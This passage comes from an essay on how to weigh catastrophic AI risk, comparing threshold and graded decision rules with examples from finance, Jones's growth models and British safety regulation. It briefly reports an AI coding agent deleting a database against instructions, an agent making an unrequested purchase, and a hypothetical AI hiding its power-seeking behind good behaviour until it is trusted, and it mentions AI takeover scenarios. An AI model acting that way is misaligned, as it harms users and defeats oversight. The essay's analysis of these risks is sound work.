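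How much a tiny improvement matters also depends on what is at stake. An improvement of 0.0004 of a percentage point is worth nothing to a drone company, but applied to the survival of eight billion people, it would save 32,000 lives in expectation. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) recommends log odds for cases like this, where a small difference between two probabilities matters much more than subtraction suggests. Yudkowsky himself later proposed that people who expect an AI catastrophe should try to improve humanity's log odds of survival. By that measure, improving the odds from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against is as great an achievement as raising a probability from 15 to 47 per cent.

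Some systems don't have a steep part. In a LessWrong comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a reader who had worked at a consulting company objected that large companies treat fraud as a yearly cost. They would go bankrupt if their losses grew a hundredfold, but they consider that unlikely, so they take some precautions and skip the elaborate ones.

Coral similarly accepts that if a failure can't destroy anything important, it is probably better to fix faults as they appear. She asks whether the drones carry only a limited share of the company's cash, whether the company could repay every customer for a day's losses, and whether it checks paper receipts daily. Amber answers no to all three. With such measures, the company would lose a day's takings in a breach and could learn from the mistake. Engineers can therefore sometimes change how suddenly a danger increases,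 as well as how close they are to the point where it does.

### Whether partial success is enough

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI, which would far surpass humans, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. On the book's website, in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they answer no. They say that developers who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, and that the results could be excellent. But they expect a partly aligned AI to lead to catastrophe rather than a partly good outcome.

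So alignment comes in degrees, but the outcome changes almost all at once, when alignment is nearly complete. Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that machine intelligence has thresholds at which abilities jump, but they say their argument doesn't depend on this. The catastrophe in their book involves AIs not far beyond human ability. They place the sudden change at the point where an AI becomes powerful enough to prevent correction. Researchers can study weaker AIs and correct their mistakes, but the first AI to reach that point will differ from the weaker ones in many ways, and researchers won't get a second try.

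Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that acts well 95 per cent of the time, which might not be enough. If an AI takes 100 decisions that nobody can reverse, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability it is 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 90. A gradual improvement in reliability can therefore sharply raise the chance that every decision goes well. If people could catch and undo most of the bad decisions, 95 per cent might be adequate. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about something this arithmetic leaves out, that good behaviour by a weak AI may be poor evidence of what a powerful one would do.

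Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, looks for ways to reduce risk at the margin and has applied the same thinking to the company's own policy. (His wife co-founded Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in it.) He rejects the idea that the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face almost certain disaster. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity remains reckless. His earlier essay, *Success without dignity*, argues that there would be a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working to prevent it hardly grew.

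His optimism rests partly on an intermediate period when AIs have roughly human ability. He thinks fairly simple measures could get useful work out of these AIs, even if some of them were misaligned. A few months of this work could yield millions of person-years of research before anyone built a superintelligence. He also thinks partial adoption of safety measures would help, because the AIs of responsible companies could detect and resist rogue ones.

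Karnofsky's even odds put humanity at the steepest point of a logistic curve, where improving the odds by a tenth raises the chance of success by 2.4 percentage points. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about the curve's shape and still disagree about how much small improvements help, because they disagree about where humanity is on it. That disagreement is largely about how likely AIs are to seek power and whether the intermediate period will be long enough to use.

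The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. In its present form it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak likewise expects society to survive as long as more computing power is devoted to defence than to attack.

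Barak expects damage to follow an S-curve as an attacker's effort grows, and thinks very large attacks are disproportionately hard. Killing a thousand people at once, for example, is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. Better defences stretch the curve, so the attacker needs more effort to do the same damage. He therefore rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. That hypothesis places a threshold in technology itself, whereas Barak sees no level of intelligence at which one misaligned system means doom. A reader of his essay objected that the number of people one malicious person can kill has kept growing with technology.

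Barak concedes that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if no others opposed it. His argument therefore depends on most powerful AIs siding with the defenders. Suppose ten equally powerful systems each have a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that six or more are misaligned is 0.6 per cent. If shared training methods mean that either all ten are misaligned or none are, it is 20 per cent. Karnofsky also thinks that humanity would be in great trouble if almost all AIs tried to take over, even for different reasons. Barak's argument is convincing for one rogue system among many sound ones, but it offers little reassurance if all developers make the same mistake.

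### Degrees of losing control

Many outcomes are possible between a model ignoring an instruction and the end of humanity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who devised Apollo Research's three bands, placed these outcomes on two scales, severity and persistence. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun, including stopping the AI from doing more.

The lowest band, "deviation", covers harm that people can contain easily. In one case, an AI coding system deleted a company's database after users told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user asked it only to find the cheapest option. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

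The researchers reviewed 130 works to find the bands and found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 of these, eight bounded and four strict, were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ranged from \$30 billion to \$550 trillion, so none fell into the lowest band, whose upper limit is about \$1.4 billion.

The researchers used a single estimate of economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. Their chart therefore can't show a disaster that is terrible but short, or one that is mild but impossible to stop, and these are the cases where two scales would be most useful. They also chose scenarios that others had already written, and the economic damage from extinction is unusually easy to estimate. The gap between the extinction scenarios and the rest may therefore reflect what writers like to imagine and what economists can measure.

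The taxonomy shows that the results of losing control can differ enormously, which is a good reason not to plan only for extinction, but it doesn't establish that control slips away gradually. Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is, and they warn that one band can cascade into the next. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control if something sets it off. Companies might enter that state gradually, by letting a system do a little more each time. A misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction could then bring disaster quickly, and it might be impossible to tell afterwards when control was lost.

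### Finding out which shape holds

The best evidence would be a long record of accidents at different levels of exposure, such as the one aviation has. Barak cites a rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by roughly two orders of magnitude. Such a record shows how risk responds to improvements, but nobody can compile one for extinctions. Barak points out that developers of advanced AI don't have 50 years, and that they can't reduce success to a single measure such as a safe landing.

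A clean record at low exposure is weak evidence about the shape of the risk curve. On the S-curve in the table, the chance of disaster at an exposure of 20 is about 0.25 per cent, so an operator could easily run 100 trials there without an accident, just as they could if the curve were a step at 50. A run of 100 trials without a disaster rules out only risks above roughly 3 per cent, and only at the exposures tested.

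Researchers can learn more by varying one thing at a time. For example, they could give teams of simulated attackers ten hours to get past a model's safeguards, then a hundred, then a thousand, and record how often they succeed. A steady increase would suggest that each improvement in the safeguards helps. If nearly all teams failed at ten hours and nearly all succeeded at a hundred, the developer would know that improvements matter in that range. Researchers could also check whether models from different companies fail on the same tasks, since Barak's argument depends on failures being at least partly independent.

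None of these tests would settle what happens after a point of no return. Minor incidents such as the deleted database could serve as warnings, and if they grew steadily worse as AIs gained more permissions, that would suggest the danger is gradual. But their absence would be only weak evidence of safety. Karnofsky suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Such an AI would be like the bridge that fails years after the overload, because months of good behaviour would not distinguish it from a safe system.

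Developers can at least measure how well they detect hidden flaws. Among other projects, Karnofsky recommends deliberately training AI models to be deceptive and seeing what exposes them. If inspectors who didn't know which models had been altered caught four out of five of them, that would give a rough figure for how far to trust the absence of warning signs. The true figure could be lower, because planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

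## How each framing weighs risk against benefit

A company may know roughly how often its inspectors miss a flaw and still need a rule for turning an estimate of risk into a decision. Suppose it has several options, such as releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to vetted users or holding it back. Option $x$ brings a benefit $B(x)$ and a probability $p(x)$ of a catastrophe that would cost $L$. Under threshold framing, the company chooses the most beneficial option whose risk is no higher than a limit $p^*$:

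$$\max_x \; B(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(x) \le p^*$$

Under graded framing, it chooses the option with the largest benefit after subtracting the expected loss:

$$\max_x \; B(x) - p(x)\,L$$

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10,000 million and the limit on its probability is 0.001. The company is considering two releases, and holding either back would bring no benefit and no risk.

| | Release A | Release B |
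|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.0009 | 0.0011 |
| Benefit | 1 | 50 |
| Expected loss | 9 | 11 |
| Benefit minus expected loss | −8 | 39 |
| Decision under the threshold rule | Release | Hold back |
| Decision under the graded rule | Hold back | Release |

Under the threshold rule, the company releases a model that does more harm than good on average, and holds back one whose benefit is more than four times its expected loss. The two models' risks differ by only 2 in 10,000. If the company's estimates could be wrong by a fifth, it can't be sure which release is within the limit.

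Thresholds do worst when benefits vary widely, as in this example, where A is nearly useless and B is very useful. For a release with a benefit of exactly 10, both rules set the cut-off at a risk of 0.001. A company whose releases all have benefits of about 10 would therefore make nearly the same decisions under either rule, and with the threshold it wouldn't have to estimate benefits.

### The price that a limit implies

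A company that keeps to a limit gives up some benefit to avoid some risk. Economists call the benefit given up per unit of risk avoided, at the limit, the *shadow price*. If $B^*(p^*)$ is the largest benefit available within the limit, the shadow price is the rate at which this benefit would grow if someone relaxed the limit slightly:

$$\lambda = \frac{dB^*}{dp^*}$$

Suppose the company can choose how widely to release a model, and a wider release brings more benefit and more risk. The benefit grows with the square root of the risk and is 20 at the limit of 0.001. Accepting another 0.0001 of risk would bring roughly one more unit of benefit, so the shadow price is about 10,000. That equals $L$, so a company that followed the graded rule would also stop at 0.001.

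If another model is twice as useful at every level of risk, the shadow price at the limit doubles to 20,000, and under the graded rule the company would accept a risk of 0.004. For a model half as useful, the shadow price is 5,000, and the company would stop at 0.00025. One limit therefore implies three different shadow prices for the same catastrophe, and it is too strict for the most useful model and too lax for the least useful one.

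Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, distinguish mathematical equivalence between two models from economic equivalence, and argue that analysts lose much of practical use when they replace a priced model with a probability limit. According to a published reply, the example in their paper was wrong. The distinction is still useful here because a limit of 0.001 and a price of 10,000 give the same answer for one model and different answers for the other two.

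The company's decisions on releases A and B also imply inconsistent values of $L$, the loss from a catastrophe. By holding back B, the company gives up a benefit of 50 to avoid a risk of 0.0011, which makes sense only if $L$ is more than about 45,000. By releasing A, it accepts a risk of 0.0009 for a benefit of 1, which makes sense only if $L$ is less than about 1,100.

A shadow price can also help to defend a limit by showing that the limit costs little. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has suggested capping the existential risk each leading AI company may incur at, for example, 1 per cent a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a similar ceiling for a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research into more capable models. Under one policy, the laboratory first puts all its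 computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the original speed and puts any spare computing power into more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in Gan's benchmark for development at full speed. Customers lose services worth 13 per cent of the five-year total.

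Gan doesn't convert services and risk into one unit, but dividing one by the other shows that customers give up an average of roughly a fifth of 1 per cent of five years' services for each percentage point of catastrophe risk avoided. That looks like a small loss. The figures come from a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate the method better than they establish the size of the loss. Customers would also lose more if safety research turned out to be less productive, because the laboratory would have to delay longer to stay below the same risk ceiling.

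### Dividing one risk into many

Suppose the company makes ten releases like A, and their risks are independent. Each passes. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{10} \approx 0.009$$

which is nine times the limit. If the company had put the same ten products into a single release, it would have failed. A company near its limit therefore has a reason to divide its plans into smaller parts. Under the graded rule, dividing them makes almost no difference. Each release has an expected loss of 9 and a benefit of 1, and all ten together have an expected loss of about 90 and a benefit of 10.

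The obvious fix is to limit the total risk over a period, but the total depends on how many organisations have an allowance. Gan calculates that at 1 per cent a month, the chance of one company causing a catastrophe is about 11 per cent over a year. If five companies each used their full allowance and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 45 per cent.

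A limit on total risk also changes how managers choose between releases. Under a yearly allowance, they get the most benefit by favouring those with the highest benefit per unit of risk. B would bring about 45,000 per unit and A only 1,100, so they would choose B first. The last release to fit within the allowance then sets one shadow price for the whole year. This can remove much of the inconsistency, although the limit may still be too high or too low.

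### When a test makes things worse

Suppose a free test would show whether A's risk is 0.0002 or 0.0016, which are equally likely. The average, 0.0009, is within the limit, so without the test the company releases A and gets a benefit of 1. With the test, it has to hold A back half the time, and its average benefit falls to 0.5. A company that cares only about its benefit within the limit does better by not testing.

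The test is nonetheless good for everyone else. It lowers the average risk that the company imposes from 0.0009 to 0.0001, because the company no longer makes the release in the dangerous case. The expected loss falls from 9 to 1, which far outweighs the lost half-unit of benefit. This gain doesn't count under the threshold rule because the risk was already within the limit.

Under the graded rule, a free test can't make the company worse off by its own estimate. Suppose A's benefit were 5 instead of 1. Without the test, the company would hold A back, since the expected loss is 9. With the test, it would release A if the risk turned out to be 0.0002 and gain 3, so the test would be worth 1.5 on average. With the original benefit of 1, the test is worth nothing, because the company would hold A back whatever the result.

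Operations researchers call a limit on the probability of failure a *chance constraint*. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gives an example in which information has negative value under such a constraint, and perfect information is worth even less than a sample. Jagannathan later replaced the constraint with a utility function, and the anomaly disappeared. LaValle objected, in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, that this produced a different problem, so it didn't refute Blau's example. The objection is sound, because replacing the threshold with a graded rule avoids the difficulty without showing that the threshold is free of it.

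The difficulty arises because the company can't ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the standard explanation that free information never hurts someone who maximises expected benefit because they can always ignore it. The paper also shows that information can hurt a cautious decision-maker, one who judges each option by its lowest plausible expected value, if they have to act on it. A company under a limit is in a similar position because it can't release a model once it learns that the model is over the limit.

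The incentive reverses when a release would otherwise fail, because a test might then allow it. If a test is equally likely to show that B's risk is 0.0002 or 0.0020, the company has a 50% chance of being able to release B, and its expected benefit rises from 0 to 25. A regulator can use this incentive by treating every untested model as over the limit, so that developers have to test before they release anything. Once a model has passed, however, its developer has little to gain from further tests and may be slow to declare that a later result puts the model over the limit.

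### Counting what lies beyond the line

Banks have faced a similar problem with *value-at-risk*, a summary of how much they might lose. At the 99.9 per cent level, it is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding. A's chance of any loss is only 0.09 per cent, so its value-at-risk is zero. B's is 10,000. Setting a threshold of 0.001 on the probability of catastrophe is therefore the same as requiring value-at-risk to be zero.

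*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 0.1 per cent of cases. In A's worst 0.1 per cent, a catastrophe happens nine times in ten, so its expected shortfall is 9,000. B's is 10,000. By this measure, the two releases are almost equally dangerous. Expected shortfall would also rise with the size of the catastrophe, whereas A's value-at-risk would stay at zero even if the loss were a million times as great.

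In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties a good measure of risk should have. One of these is *subadditivity*, which means that the risk of two positions together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value-at-risk can fail this test. Two releases like A have a value-at-risk of zero each but 10,000 together, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.18 per cent. Their expected shortfall is 9,000 each and about 10,008 together, well below the sum of 18,000.

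Subadditivity matters to anyone who divides up a risk limit. If a bank gives each of ten departments an expected-shortfall allowance of 1,000, the bank's total expected shortfall can't exceed 10,000. With value-at-risk, all ten can report zero while the bank as a whole faces a large loss. *Subadditivity re–examined* argues that value-at-risk is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to use a more complicated measure. That may be true of ordinary financial assets, but it gives little support for using value-at-risk on a release that usually does no harm and occasionally causes a catastrophe, as the two releases like A show.

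Expected shortfall corrects how a threshold treats the size of a loss, but it leaves out what the company would gain by taking the risk. A regulator who capped expected shortfall at 9,500 would therefore still allow A and block B, so the measure doesn't settle the dispute between the two framings.

### When the estimate is wrong

The example so far assumes that the company knows the probabilities, which favours graded framing. Suppose instead that it has underestimated B's risk tenfold, so the true probability is 0.011 and the expected loss is 110. Following the graded rule, the company would release B expecting a net gain of 39, when the average result would be a net loss of 60. It would have held B back under the threshold rule.

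In this case, though, the company was partly lucky. If it had estimated B's risk at 0.0009, about a twelfth of the true value, it would have released B under either rule. The threshold does limit the consequences of a given error. If no estimate is more than ten times too low, no release that passes has a true risk above 0.01. The graded rule sets no such limit, because a large enough benefit can justify any risk short of certainty. An estimated benefit of 2,000 would justify an estimated risk of 0.15. If the true risk were 0.3, the expected loss would be 3,000.

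A careful user of the graded rule would allow for mistakes in the risk estimate. If there is a chance $q$ that B's true risk is ten times the estimate, its average risk is $0.0011 + 0.0099q$. The expected loss exceeds the benefit once $q$ is above about 39 per cent. So the company should still release B if it thinks the chance of such an error is one in five, but not if it thinks the chance is one in two. The graded rule therefore requires a reasonable view of how far wrong the estimate might be, though not certainty about the risk.

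It is hard for a company to judge its own work. Its errors also don't cancel out when it chooses the release that looks best. If it compares twenty possible releases with similar true values, the one it ranks first is probably one whose risk it has underestimated or whose benefit it has exaggerated. Companies that use thresholds have this problem with risk, because a release is more likely to pass if its risk is underestimated. Companies that treat risk as a matter of degree have the problem with both risk and benefit.

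### Ruin

Maximising an average can lead to disaster when a single loss ends everything. If a gamble triples a person's wealth nine times in ten and otherwise takes all of it, the average result is 2.7 times the stake. Someone who maximises expected wealth will therefore accept, and will accept again after each win. The chance of having anything left is 12 per cent after twenty rounds and less than one in 37,000 after a hundred. The average stays enormous because it includes the tiny chance of winning every round and ending up with a vast fortune.

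In general, the chance of surviving $n$ independent exposures with risk $p$ is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each release carries a 0.001 risk of ruin, the chance of avoiding ruin is about 90 per cent after 100 releases and 37 per cent after 1,000. A limit on each release therefore doesn't prevent ruin. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 releases, a company would have to keep the risk of each one to about one in 100,000. Compounding is a good reason to limit the total risk, but it gives little support to any fixed limit on separate decisions.

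Graded framing can take ruin into account if $L$ includes everything that the catastrophe would prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would also rule out a thousand later projects, each worth a net 39. That adds 39,000 to the loss, so B's expected loss rises from 11 to about 54, and the company should hold B back. Similarly, the gambler needs to count satisfaction instead of money. Someone who already has enough to live on may gain little from tripling their wealth and lose nearly everything they care about by going bankrupt.

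### Fat tails

The size of the loss can be as hard to estimate as its probability. Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, argued in 2009 that expected loss can be infinite if the probability of outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*.

Suppose every event of some kind kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than $s$ is

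$$P(S > s) = \left(\frac{1000}{s}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, an event has a one-in-ten chance of killing more than 10,000 people, a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing more than 100,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in event size adds about 2,300 deaths to the expected toll, so the total would grow without limit if there were no maximum. An event can kill at most the eight billion people alive, which makes the expected toll about 17,000.

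If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the expected toll is about 5.7 million, more than 300 times as high. Yet a researcher who had observed ten events would find it hard to tell which case applied. They would expect about one of the ten to have killed more than 10,000 people in the first case and about three in the second, and chance could easily produce that difference. The expected loss here depends mainly on events nobody has seen.

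A limit on the chance of more than a million deaths is less sensitive to $\alpha$. That chance is 0.1 per cent when $\alpha$ is 1 and 3.2 per cent when it is 0.5, a difference of about 30 times instead of 300. A regulator can also set such a limit without deciding how bad extinction would be. But the limit is less sensitive partly because it leaves out how many people would die beyond the first million, which may matter most.

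### Whose loss counts

The graded rule gives the right answer only if $L$ covers everyone's losses. Suppose B's developer would lose 200 in a catastrophe and the public would bear the remaining 9,800. If the developer counts only its own losses, its expected loss from the release is 0.22, and it would release B even if the risk were almost 25 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between two developers of advanced AI. A planner who cared about both developers would count the damage from a catastrophe twice, because both would suffer it, and would set the conditions for deployment accordingly. The paper concludes that without a planner, the developers most concerned about existential risk and their rivals' weak precautions have the strongest incentive to race, even if their own safety research is inadequate.

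A limit set by someone outside the race reduces the problem, because the developer can obey it without caring about other people. But the developer still has a reason to understate $p$, so outsiders need to check the estimate. A government could instead charge developers for the risk they impose, and some safety regulators combine a limit with a price.

Counting everyone's losses doesn't make the distribution of risks and benefits fair. The benefits of B might go to customers in rich countries while most of the people who would die live elsewhere. A limit on each person's risk, like the guaranteed minimum that Waldron considers, would give those people some protection.

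### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has applied the graded approach to AI as a whole. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a technology that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. He asks how long people should use it. If they use it for $T$ years, consumption per person grows from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$ and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, where $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ the yearly risk. He looks for the value of $T$ that maximises

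$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Here $u$ is utility, the satisfaction people get from consumption, and death has a utility of zero. Jones starts by valuing a year of life in the United States at about \$250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption. As people become richer, an extra dollar means less to them, and they would give up more dollars to survive. They should stop when a year of life is worth $g/\delta$ years of consumption, which is ten with these figures.

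How long people should use the technology depends on their risk aversion, which Jones represents by $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people are. They should use the technology for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is 2, utility levels off towards a maximum, so they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is 3, the acceptable chance of extinction is 2 per cent.

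If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio $g/\delta$ falls to five. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, which is more than this ratio, so people should not use the technology at all for any of these values of $\gamma$. Jones says he made up both levels of risk for illustration. The best policy in his model can therefore change from 40 years of use to none because of a difference in risk that no expert can measure.

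The table gives the highest single, immediate risk of extinction worth taking in his richer model. Without AI, growth is 2 per cent and each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year. In a "singularity", consumption instantly becomes infinite.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
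| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with a $\gamma$ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly more attractive than fast growth, because they are already close to the maximum utility that consumption can give. But someone who risks death for a longer life is trading years of life for years of life, and the gain doesn't shrink as they grow richer. Valuing the future more highly can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the singularity case with a $\gamma$ of 2, it lowers that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't reduce mortality, but raises it from about 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves mortality.

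Each figure in the table is a threshold that Jones derives from the benefits. A regulator who simply chose a limit of 5 per cent would be close to his answer for a $\gamma$ of 2 with no medical gains, but far from most of the others. This sensitivity to assumptions is a serious weakness if people want a number from the model. However, it isn't a reason to prefer a fixed limit, because whoever sets one faces the same questions about wealth, health and the future, and may answer them without noticing.

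Some of Jones's assumptions make extinction look less bad than many people think it is. In his model, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. A forum post that extends his model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, does consider pauses. Its results, which changed in August 2025 after a coding error was found, now show that a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

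In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He uses the figure of about \$10 million per life that American agencies apply to safety policies. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth \$100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. In his baseline, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent.

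Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and about two-thirds of the simulations justified spending at least 1 per cent. In the remaining third, the best level was usually zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones placed no value on future generations in any of these calculations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes. People who weigh risks by degree may therefore demand far more precaution than governments take now.

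Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing scenarios in which AI takes over. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. They say only unbounded utility, as in Jones's case with a $\gamma$ of 1, could overturn this result. Jones's mortality figures suggest that longer lives could also overturn it, since people with bounded utility would accept an extinction risk of more than a quarter to live twice as long. The risk worth taking may therefore depend more on how many deaths from disease and old age AI could prevent than on how rich it could make people.

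## Safety regulation that uses both limits and degrees

Governments can combine a fixed limit with a full weighing of costs against benefits. British safety regulators and Dutch flood engineers have done so for decades, and some of the weaknesses of this approach have appeared.

### The British framework

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, enforces a duty on employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", with no numerical limit. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in a 1949 judgment that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reproduces. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if these are in "gross disproportion" to it. Specialists call the resulting level of risk ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

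This is a graded rule with a bias towards safety. On its own it sets no upper limit on risk, so an employer could run an extremely dangerous process if every further precaution were very expensive. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE wrote them for nuclear power first, then extended them to all industries in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

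To apply the framework, an assessor estimates the yearly chance that the work will kill an exposed person. If the chance is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, HSE regards the risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits. The operator must reduce the risk or stop the work, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. If the chance is below 1 in a million, HSE calls the risk broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further precautions, though the legal duty still applies. Between those limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth.

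HSE chose this mixture because it found problems with each simpler rule. A limit on each person's risk protects people equally, but regulators who rely on it alone often plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits alone sets no upper limit on risk. Requiring the best technology everywhere would force furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

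HSE has no formula for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. Its nuclear specialists start from a rule of thumb that precautions for workers may cost up to three times their benefit, and precautions for the public up to twice their benefit if the risk is low and ten times if it is high. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any precaution that costs more than its benefit, and the paper *ALARP* tries to resolve this conflict. Because the allowed ratio of cost to benefit grows with the risk, the shadow price of risk rises as an operator approaches the upper limit, which makes the jump there less abrupt.

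HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values a prevented death at £1,336,800, a figure from 2003. The benefit of preventing the deaths is therefore

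$$20 \times 1{,}336{,}800 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 25 \approx 6{,}684$$

pounds, and the injuries bring the total to £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. It could refuse a system that cost £500,000. It might well have to install one that cost £50,000, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject.

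The result depends heavily on the accident rate. If the explosion were ten times as likely, the company would have to spend ten times as much. HSE warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a cost slightly above the cut-off doesn't prove that a precaution is unreasonable. Operators also can't use such a calculation to justify an intolerable risk.

Most employers never need to calculate anything, because HSE expects them to follow established good practice, such as fitting guards to moving machinery, and finds that this is usually enough. The upper limits seldom decide a case. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming and forestry died at work and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, while the limit was 1 in 1,000. HSE had based that limit on the activities that are hardest to control, so it can't explain the lower death rates, but the figures don't show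 how much the duty to reduce risk contributed to them.

HSE also varied its rules with the type of danger. In 2001 it had two kinds of limit for hazardous substances in workplace air. If scientists could identify a safe level of exposure and employers could reasonably achieve it, that level became the limit. If scientists could find no safe level, as with many substances that cause cancer, employers had to keep exposure below a maximum and then reduce it as far as was reasonably practicable.

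### Disasters that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish an accident that kills one person from an accident that kills a hundred, as long as each person's chance of dying is the same. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that companies often confuse the two kinds of risk. Some reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. In fact, the individual limit stays the same however many people are in danger, and large accidents need a separate test. (The paper draws on its authors' experience as consultants rather than on a survey.)

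That test uses a *frequency-number curve*, or F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, $N$, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, $F$, of accidents that kill at least $N$ people. Both scales are logarithmic. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 5 people and a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that kills 60. Its curve is at 0.0011 for up to 5 deaths, drops to 0.0001 for 6 to 60 deaths, and ends at 60.

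The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the plant's curve must stay below it everywhere. HSE fixes one point on the line by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The line's slope then determines how rare larger accidents must be.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit with a slope of −1 | Limit with a slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
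| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

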